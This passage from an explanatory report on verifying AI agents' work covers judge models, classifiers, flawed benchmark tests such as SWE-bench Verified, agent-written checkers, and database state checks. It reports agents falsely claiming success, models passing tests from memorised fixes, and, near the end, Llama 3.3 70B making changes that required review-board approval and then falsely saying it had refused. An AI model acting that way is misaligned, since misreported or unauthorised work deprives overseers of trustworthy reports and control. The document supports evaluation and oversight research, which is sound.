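Training can also help. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that in early testing Codex often falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI then penalised the model for results inconsistent with its actions and rewarded it for admitting that something was missing. On artificial test cases, the share of correct admissions rose from 15% to 85%.

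Newer models misreport their work even less often. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into it. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is also less likely than earlier ones to claim that unfinished work is finished. Advani's rates are therefore probably too high for the best current agents. But OpenAI still gives overclaiming success as an example of the low-severity misbehaviour it finds in coding work, and the ratio on the tempting tasks doesn't show how often either model misreports its work in ordinary use.

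### Judge models as readers of the run

Instead of trusting the agent, people often have a judge model read the record of the run and decide whether the work succeeded. (The section on citations covers judge models with the narrower job of comparing a citation with its source.) Advani tested five judges with five prompts on about 300 customer-service runs.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. Showing three of the judges the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise the highest score.

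Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident wording as proof of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to runs whose closing messages claimed success than to runs whose messages admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. But wording can't be the only cause of the judges' errors, because removing the closing message raised the AUROC of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only from 0.58 to 0.64.

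The best judge scored 0.54 on the AppWorld runs, which had no closing message. Advani concludes that the judges mistook long sequences of actions for completed work. This result is much weaker evidence against judges than it appears. The test compared false successes with honest failures, so every run in it had failed. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored 0.5. The judges also saw only which operations the agent had called, not the data returned.

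### Simple classifiers for triage

Advani also trained much simpler programs to recognise false successes. They count words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which counts go with failure. On customer-service tasks that were not in the training data, one such classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

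The classifier has an advantage over a general-purpose judge because it learns from actual outcomes in the same kind of work. The judge may count "your refund has been successfully processed" as evidence of success, while the classifier can learn how often that phrase appears when the refund is missing.

Part of the advantage may come from how Advani labelled the data. The phrase lists selected false successes that used this kind of wording, but nobody filtered the true successes the same way. Advani found that removing the 30 most useful features barely changed the score, and that a classifier that never saw the closing message still reached 0.92. However, the first test had the same tasks in its training and test data, so the classifier could also have learned which tasks tend to fail. The AppWorld classifier's score of 0.95 is less useful because that classifier separated false claims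 of success from admissions of failure, which the agent's recorded status already shows.

In practice, the classifier is useful for choosing which runs a person should check. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms. It takes about a millisecond per run, so a company could use it on every run.

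Advani's comparison of the classifier's 72% with the best judge's 13%, both at a 10% flag rate, is unfair because the reported figures imply that false successes were much more common in the judge's test runs. The share of false successes caught equals the flag rate times the share of flags that are correct, divided by the share of runs that are false successes. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies that about 7% of its test runs were false successes. For the judge, 58% of flags were correct, which implies about 45%. At that rate, even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs could have caught only a little over a fifth of the false successes. The classifier still leads on AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are, by 0.83 to 0.64.

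The classifier also transfers poorly. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored at most 0.69 on average. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised this to 0.83, but someone has to check the true state of the system to label them.

### Comparing two attempts

Kwok and colleagues offer a more favourable case for judges. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees two attempts at the same task and scores each on a 20-point scale. An ordinary judge would output only the most likely score, so two attempts often tie. Their method reads the probability that the model assigns to every possible score and takes the average:

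$$s_{c,k} = \sum_{g} \phi(v_g)\,p_{c,k}(v_g)$$

Here $p_{c,k}(v_g)$ is the probability of score $v_g$ under criterion $c$ in reading $k$, and $\phi(v_g)$ is the score's numerical value. The judge reads each attempt several times under several criteria, such as whether the attempt meets the specification and whether its logs show errors. The attempt's final score is the mean of $s_{c,k}$ over all criteria and readings.

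On Terminal-Bench, an ordinary judge tied in 27% of comparisons, and averaging removed the ties. For the two database-query runs described in the first section, a five-point judge tied in 88 of 100 readings and preferred the correct run in the other 12. Averaging over 20 points produced no ties, but it preferred the wrong run 23 times and the correct one 77 times. Over many pairs, averaging preferred the correct attempt 73–78% of the time, depending on the settings.

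The judge then chose among several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 83.1% for a typical attempt to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated health records, it rose from 70.2% to 73.3%. The judge achieved about 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified.

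Kwok's 78% pairwise accuracy and Advani's AUROC of 0.64 are not directly comparable, although both measure how often a judge ranks a right run above a wrong one. Kwok's pairs share a task, so the judge can see what one attempt did and the other left out, while Advani's measure mixes tasks. Advani also kept only the failures that claimed success, whereas Kwok's failed attempts presumably include some that visibly crashed or gave up. Advani's judges gave a yes or no with a stated confidence, which is a cruder score than an average over probabilities.

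Researchers could separate these explanations by using Kwok's method to score pairs of customer-service runs on the same task, one a true success and one a false success. Accuracy near 78% would suggest that Advani's judges mainly needed a better way of comparing and scoring runs. If accuracy stayed near 64%, false successes would be hard to spot even with a good method.

A comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to accept. On 7.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, none of the five attempts was right, and the judge still had to pick one.

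### Whether the record can mislead

Judges and classifiers both depend on the record of the run, which the harness writes. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, the software packages that supply a harness, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. SWE-agent, one of the 16, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but the record it saves omits both the reply and the rejection. Such replies were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

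Records are still very useful. Three models identified the fault the agent had worked on in 74–91% of runs when they read the records, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But the models overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words.

The models were also poor at noticing tampering. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or invented one entry in each of 115 records. One model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

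A cryptographic seal doesn't solve this, because it shows only that nobody changed the record after the harness wrote it. When the researchers made a harness omit or invent messages as it wrote the record, the seal still passed as valid in all 28 runs.

A second log, kept outside the harness, recorded every message to and from the model and every program the agent started. A mechanical comparison of the two logs, using rules fixed before the runs, found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A record that the agent wrote "the tests pass" doesn't prove that they did. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it, so the message log contained the same false result. The program log exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failing result to alter, because it held the exit code, the number a program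 returns to signal success or failure.

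## Test suites: what a pass shows

A test suite is a collection of tests, like those for the billing script, that a developer can run with one command. A suite can contain thousands of tests, each pairing an input with an expected result. Suites are convenient for coding agents because many exist before the agent starts work, and it can rerun them after every change.

### Three passes and a wrong bill

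Suppose the rule at the company with the faulty billing script is that a customer who switches plans pays for the most expensive plan they held that month. The customer who moved from a 60-dollar plan to a 120-dollar plan in March owed 120 dollars, but the script charged 180. An agent replaces the calculation with a short Python function. Its input, `plans`, is a list of the customer's plan prices in the order they held them, and `plans[-1]` means the last item.

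```python
def monthly_bill(plans):
    return plans[-1]
```

| Input | Expected bill | Actual bill |
|---|---|---|
| [60] | 60 | 60 |
| [120] | 120 | 120 |
| [60, 120] | 120 | 120 |

All three tests pass, but the function is wrong. It charges for the customer's latest plan, so a customer who moves from a 120-dollar plan to a 60-dollar plan gets a bill for 60 dollars. Customers who pay too little seldom complain, so the company might not notice for months.

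The next version follows the rule and also handles a customer with no plan:

```python
def monthly_bill(plans):
    if not plans:
        raise ValueError("customer has no plan this month")
    return max(plans)
```

Suppose a fourth test requires an empty list to produce an error with the exact words "no plan found". The function gets every bill right but fails this test. If another program searches the error log for those words, the wording is a real requirement. But if nobody told the agent the wording, it could pass only by guessing.

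A test suite samples what a program does but doesn't define what it should do. The two functions agree on every input in the table, and only the company's rule shows which is right. If the company has ten plans at different prices and a customer can hold up to three in a row, there are 910 possible inputs, and the first function gets 570 of them wrong. Three tests with randomly chosen inputs would have had only about a 5% chance of missing the bug. The three actual tests missed it because their author was thinking about the complaint, which concerned an upgrade.

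Random tests can also put a rough upper limit on how often a program fails. If it fails on a share $f$ of inputs, $n$ random tests all pass with probability $(1-f)^n$. At a 1% failure rate, 300 tests would all pass only 5% of the time, so 300 passes are decent evidence that the rate is lower. This holds only if the random inputs resemble those the program will receive in use, and if someone knows the right output for each.

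### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the expected result, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one. A computer can generate 300 customers in a moment, but somebody who knows the company's rule has to work out the 300 correct bills. If the agent calculates the expected bills with the function it is testing, the tests will pass even if the function is wrong.

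One way around this is to test a property that must hold for every input. Under the company's rule, holding an extra plan can never lower the bill. The first function charges 120 dollars for [120] and 60 for [120, 60], which exposes the bug even if nobody knows the correct bill. However, a function that charges everyone 1,000 dollars would pass this test.

Expected results can also come from the program's past behaviour. A regression test checks that something that worked before a change still works after it. This protects good behaviour, but it can also preserve mistakes. If the company had recorded March's bills as expected results before the repair, the suite would now pass only if the bill came to 180 dollars.

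It also matters whether the agent can see the tests. Visible tests give it feedback while it works. Hidden tests, which someone runs only after the agent finishes, can serve as the separate final check described earlier, but they are fair only if the agent could learn from the task description or the existing code what they require. A later section covers agents that cheat on tests.

### Testing the tests

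Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects errors. The tester makes a small deliberate error in a working program and reruns the suite. In the correct billing function, the tester might change `max(plans)` to `plans[-1]`. The three original tests would still pass, which shows that the suite has no test for a downgrade. A test that expects 120 for [120, 60] would catch the change. The idea goes back at least to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward.

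Some mutations don't change what the program does. Replacing `max` with sorting the prices and taking the last one gives the same bill, so no test should fail, and a person may have to read the code to see why none did.

A more serious limitation is that mutation testing finds only false passes. The test that requires the words "no plan found" would catch many mutations but still reject a correct function. Finding false rejections requires several correct programs that solve the problem in different ways. Benchmarks for coding agents supply these because many models attempt the same problems.

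### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose history appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and pairs an issue, such as a bug report, with the pull request (a proposed code change) that the project accepted to resolve it. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code but should pass after a correct fix. The second set consists of regression tests, which should pass both before and after the fix.

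With this design, nobody has to write an oracle for each problem, because the tests came with the human fix. But developers had written many of these tests to check a particular change, so the tests could depend on details of that change. To remove bad problems, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem. In August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark in model announcements.

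By early 2026 the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the human fix that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name crashed before the tests could run.
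- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 kept failing, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those without having seen the answers, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above what models had already reached. Because of how the problems were chosen, the audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too easy.

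Some models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these came from the web framework Django, and its hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

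The two faults make each other worse. A model that has never seen the human fix fails an over-specific test even when its solution works, while a model that remembers the fix can use the name the test requires, so part of the score measured memory. OpenAI's examples don't show how many points came from memory, but the company stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

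The replacement benchmark had the same problem. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company stopped recommending the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A team of AI agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

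This second audit also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers named low coverage, which can let an incomplete solution pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. So the agents were less likely than the engineers to notice that a test was missing.

### Acceptance by maintainers

Even a fair test may check less than a project needs. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter a project. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the main comparison used patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

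The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so expert review is a noisy check too. To adjust for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests. Across all problems, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score, or 35 points without the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean only 41% of the patches were good.

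Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed a functional error. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR also expects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

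METR found few false rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and judged the tests wrong on only one problem. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, while many of METR's failed patches were probably wrong. Because METR's sample covered only 27 problems, the true rate could also be as high as about 19%.

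### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading method. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

The grading still begins with ordinary tests, but it adds several other checks:

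- To accommodate solutions that use different names or wording, a language model adapts the tests to the agent's code before they run.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code. This works like mutation testing with a single mutation, the original bug.
- Limits on which files the agent may change, and by how much, catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model compares the code with written criteria for style and design.

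A solution that fails any blocker criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution and checks that an unusual but valid one doesn't fail. These checks test for both false passes and false failures, which mutation testing alone cannot do.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning through a new function. For warnings with several lines, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical to that of a correct version, so no test of the output could detect the difference. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this problem as a blocker.

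Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
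| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. This is a quality score averaged over attempts, so it doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge 49.1% of the patches.

The gap between the top two models and the others widened from about 6 points to about 14. The models may differ more in thoroughness than in their ability to satisfy a detailed request. But the tasks also became larger, and the scores can't separate the two effects.

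Human-written code was also a poor standard for judging correctness. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found rare cases that the original handled badly. In one task, an auditing agent found a security hole in the project's version.

Outsiders can't repeat these audits, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

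### When agents write the checks

Most jobs don't come with a test suite that maintainers spent 40 hours on, so agents often write their own checks. *VerifierBench* measures how well they do this. Yin and colleagues gave each agent a task's instructions and environment, then ran the checking program it wrote on hidden solutions they knew to be correct or incorrect.

The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden solutions, of which 1,566 are valid and 3,427 are not. The valid ones include a reference solution for each task, the same solution in a different format, and solutions that use a different approach. The invalid ones include unfinished work, near misses and 798 attacks, such as fake success messages.

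Yin and colleagues first checked the benchmarks that supplied their tasks. They confirmed that each original checker gave the same result on repeated runs, and that the hidden solutions would expose a checker that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution. They also used mutation testing, making 1,410 deliberate changes to the original checkers. For the tasks that remained, the hidden solutions exposed every change.

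This screening removed 45 of the 267 original tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A suite may skip a test because a file or program is missing, so a solution could pass without the test running. The fault wrongly passed 190 of the solutions the researchers built, although this doesn't show how many ordinary agents benefited from it. In another task, the checker opened a web page and looked for a pop-up alert. If the browser failed to start, the checker found no alert and passed the solution.

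All 19 models wrote checks that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21–70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, with 67% and 95%. The averages varied by type of task:

| What the check judges | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
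|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79% | 86% |
| State of a system | 80 | 28% | 85% |
| Changes to code | 47 | 40% | 91% |

The state checks were the weakest. No model's checks accepted even half of the valid solutions. On the average rates, a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 1.9, compared with 5.6 for tool calls and 4.3 for code. (These are lower limits, because a check that crashed on an invalid solution counts as neither accepting nor rejecting it.)

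In the terminal study described earlier, agents' checks passed about 90% of correct solutions. But those agents were checking their own work, and a check built on the same assumptions as the solution would pass it. The programs in *VerifierBench* also had to accept solutions that others had written.

Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. Among nine models with detailed records, these programs accounted for 88–96% of false rejections. In each of four further sets of 222 programs by GPT-6 Astra, 68–75 programs rejected everything. Most of the others accepted every valid solution. Running each program on one solution already known to be correct would therefore expose nearly all the useless ones.

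The agents tested their programs, but often on solutions that couldn't reveal the fault. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs by GPT-6 Astra. In eight cases, the agent had tested only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. One program rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task permitted such changes. The agent's sample solution changed a different file and passed. All four valid solutions in the hidden set changed an `__init__.py` file, so the program rejected them without running their code. More tests with changes to the agent's chosen file wouldn't have exposed the error, and neither would invalid solutions, which the program was right to reject.

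In the other eight cases, the agent never saw its program accept a correct solution. It admitted this in its closing message and delivered the program anyway. One of these programs had to recognise an order with three office items, but its list of office products left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions.

Asking GPT-6 Astra to reason for longer barely changed the overall results. The agents could run code in the environment only 20 times per task, and with more reasoning they reached this limit far more often. In one harness, they reached it on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, up from 4.

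Performing the task can help more. In one task, a shop customer wanted to exchange a pair of earbuds. In one harness, Opus 4.8 wrote down the exchange it expected but never ran it successfully, and its program accepted none of the nine valid solutions. In another harness, it carried out the exchange, saved the resulting system state and used that as its oracle. That program accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones.

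On the code tasks, the checks by 17 of the 19 models accepted no attacks, but GPT-5.1's checks accepted no valid solutions either.

### Rewriting Bun against an existing suite

Agents can take on much larger jobs when a strong test suite already exists. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains why Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that makes the model.

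Bun had suffered from memory errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released or fails to release memory it no longer needs. The team already ran the suite with a memory-error detector on every change and tested Bun around the clock with generated programs. Crashes still reached users, including one that happened only if a program reset a compression stream while a write was still in progress. A suite can cover only a few of the possible combinations of timing and input, whereas the Rust compiler rules out many memory errors for every input, at least in code that doesn't switch off its safety checks.

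*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report on Sumner's post, reports that the translation covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One agent wrote code, two looked for errors and another applied the fixes. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed a year. The new version passed the entire old test suite on six platforms before the team merged it, and nobody had deleted or skipped a test.

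Tests suit a translation unusually well because, for almost any input, the right output is whatever the old program produced. The agents also had no part in choosing the expected results, so their misunderstandings couldn't carry over into the tests. The billing script's old output can't serve as a standard in this way, because its old behaviour is the problem.

The pass was strong evidence, but it didn't show that the two versions were equivalent. The team later learned of 19 regressions that the suite had missed, and says it has fixed them. About 4% of the new code is also in blocks where Rust relaxes its memory checks.

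Outside evidence suggests that the new version works in practice. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code had been running on the new version since June.

Lockwood (2026) was more sceptical in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*. In late July the team had still not made a full release, and the cost estimate seemed to leave out the computers that ran the tests. Open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The increase alone doesn't show whether the bot was repairing the translation or doing other work.

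The full release came in August. The team has since used the same approach to translate an existing tool that checks TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the translation passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

Bun also aims to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. Passing Bun's own suite doesn't show how close it is to that goal, so the team runs tests from the Node.js suite too. *Bun 1.4* (2026) lists 1,517 of these tests added since the previous major version. Bun now passes 349 of 358 tests for working with files, but only 22 of 110 for the interface that debugging tools use.

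## System state: reading the record after the agent has acted

After the agent at the billing company tries to return the customer's 60 dollars, the company should look for the refund in the payments system to find out whether it worked. A developer can test a program by running it again, but issuing a second refund would not show whether the first one went through.

### The source system

A source system is the one whose record counts as fact. For a refund, that is the payments system. The refund may also appear in a support ticket, a sales dashboard and last night's copy of the database, but any of these can be out of date or wrong. One job can involve several source systems. If the job also involves customers' addresses, and these are in a separate database, a check of the whole job has to read that database too.

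The refund tool's reply is a different piece of evidence. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as $(a, r, S, S')$, where $a$ is the action, $r$ is the reply, and $S$ and $S'$ are the states of the system before and after. They call a tool atomic if the reply always matches the change from $S$ to $S'$. Many real tools aren't atomic:

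- The refund goes through, but the connection times out and the agent gets an error.
- The refund goes through, but the agent reads a copy of the database that hasn't received it yet.
- The server completes only part of the job and still reports success.
- Another person or program changes the record after the agent last read it, and the action fails.

So an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, and a success message doesn't prove that everything did.

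A checker can also miss a change if it relies on the web page instead of the saved record. WorkArena is a benchmark of browser tasks on ServiceNow, a business software platform. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) found that WorkArena's form checker compared the requested fields with the saved record, but relied on a script in the web page to detect changes to other fields. The script set a flag in the page, but submitting the form loaded a new page and usually erased the flag. In 36 valid trials, Abrich filled in an extra field and confirmed that ServiceNow had saved it. The checker was called once after submission in each trial and passed all 36.

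Checking after every field helped, but the checker still missed the extra field in all eight runs where that field came last and was a text or reference field. A repaired checker that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct runs.

### Target states, assertions and differences

The strictest method compares the final state with a target. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to read and change a database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that the benchmark gets its target by running a correct sequence of tool calls on the starting database. The agent can make different tool calls, but its final database has to match the target.

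Comparing final states is fair only if the task has one right end state. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *τ²-Bench* that τ-bench's developers carefully wrote the simulated customers' instructions to leave a single path to a solution. A final comparison also can't detect a harmful change that the agent later reversed. ToolSandbox, a similar benchmark, also checks for milestones and forbidden events during the run, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

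Assertions are more flexible. An assertion is a statement about the final state that must be true, such as "the customer's phone service is connected". In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, a setup function first breaks something, for example, by switching the simulated phone to airplane mode. The agent must then guide the customer through the repair, and any sequence of steps that makes the assertions true passes.

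Barres and colleagues built 2,285 such tasks by combining faults from 15 groups, and selected 114 for the benchmark. For each task, software confirmed that the known solution satisfied every assertion and did not solve the task before its last step. But an agent that restored the service and also moved the customer to a more expensive plan would pass unless an assertion covered the plan.

(The telecom tasks use only assertions. Other τ²-bench tasks can combine them with a database comparison, required actions, required information in the conversation, and criteria in ordinary language.)

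A difference check compares the state before and after the run, lists every row the agent added, changed or removed, and looks for changes outside a permitted list. AppWorld does part of this. It checks the final database for each of its 750 tasks against hand-written assertions (*ProST*, 2025), some of which concern differences. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich reports that the tests check which tables changed, whether any old request changed or disappeared, and whether each new request matches a coworker's share.

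### Four versions of one refund

Suppose the payments table contains one row for the customer's March bill, a charge of 180 dollars, and the customer table gives the address as 12 Mill Lane. The correct total for March is 120 dollars. The company's rules allow staff either to refund the difference or to refund the whole payment and charge the right amount. Here are four ways the run could end:

| Run | New rows in the payments table | Address afterwards | Right? |
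|---|---|---|---|
| One refund | refund 60 | 12 Mill Lane | Yes |
| Two refunds | refund 60; refund 60 | 12 Mill Lane | No |
| Refund and changed address | refund 60 | 21 Mill Lane | No |
| Full refund and new charge | refund 180; charge 120 | 12 Mill Lane | Yes |

The target state contains one new refund of 60 dollars and no other changes. (A comparison has to ignore values that differ between correct runs, such as times.) The checks give these results:

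| Check | One refund | Two refunds | Refund and changed address | Full refund and new charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state matches the target | pass | fail | fail | **fail** |
| A refund of 60 dollars exists | pass | **pass** | **pass** | **fail** |
| March charges minus refunds equal 120 | pass | fail | **pass** | pass |
| The only changes are new payment rows for this customer | pass | **pass** | fail | pass |

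The mistakes are in bold. The obvious assertion, that a refund of 60 dollars exists, is wrong for three of the four runs. The target comparison is wrong for only one, but there it rejects a valid route.

Requiring both of the last two checks to pass gives the right answer for every run, because one covers the amount and the other covers everything outside the payments table. The pair could still miss other errors. If the agent made the correct refund, then charged the customer 500 dollars by mistake and refunded that too, both checks would pass, because the total would be right and the only changes would be new payment rows.

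False rejections of this kind also occur in benchmarks. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a τ-bench customer with a family emergency who wanted to cancel or change a ticket that the rules made unchangeable. The agent correctly refused and offered a new booking, which the airline's rules allowed, and the customer accepted. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the target was an unchanged database. The run passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the booking.

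Abrich cites an audit by Dong and colleagues, who sampled 150 runs that five benchmarks for computer-use agents had marked as failed. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. This isn't the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct runs that are marked as failed.

### Unrequested changes

The postcondition covers what the agent had to change. Abrich contrasts this with the frame condition, which restricts what else may change. The name comes from the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes discussed in 1969. The problem is how a description of an action can specify both its effects and everything it leaves unchanged.

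Abrich tested whether AppWorld enforced both conditions by adding errors to correct runs, a form of mutation testing. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. Abrich then repeated the last write in the correct run for each of 48 tasks. In 33 cases, the run passed, but the repeat added no counted change to the database, so it was probably harmless. In the other 15, the repeat changed the data, and the tests passed six of those runs.

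Three of the six runs with duplicates came from the dinner task. The original tests matched each new payment request to a coworker by recipient, so two identical requests to the same person counted as one match. Abrich added an assertion that each coworker who owed money should receive exactly one request. In the other three runs, the agent added a song to a queue twice, and Abrich added a similar count for those. The new tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted the six correct runs.

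The 15 runs came from only five task designs, and Abrich chose the errors after reading the tests, so six out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often AppWorld passes bad work. Agents do make this mistake, though. Among 249 published runs from 2024 that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call with the same contents, and at least six of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed the benchmark's tests, so the gap didn't inflate those scores.

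A full difference check can find changes that nobody anticipated. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) built one for a simulated company database. After each run, software saved a copy of the whole database before the harness deleted it. Without using a language model, the software then matched the copy's rows with those from the start of the run, ignored columns such as timestamps, and compared the remaining changes with a list for that task.

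In one task, a change to a computer system needed approval from a review board, and the agent was supposed to stop and wait. The difference check found unauthorised changes in 58 runs. The benchmark's own tests checked only whether an incident had reopened and whether the status of the request had changed, so they failed the 37 runs in which the agent changed the status and passed the other 21, in which it edited something else, such as the description or the implementation plan.

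People could disagree about how serious those 21 edits were. A person has to write the list of permitted changes, and if the list is too short, the check will count harmless edits as errors. But the check at least brings the edits to someone's attention.

It also showed that in 12 of its 16 runs on this task, Llama 3.3 70B made an unauthorised change and falsely declared that it had refused to do so. Someone who relied on the declaration would have recorded a safe refusal. The other model families mostly made the changes openly.

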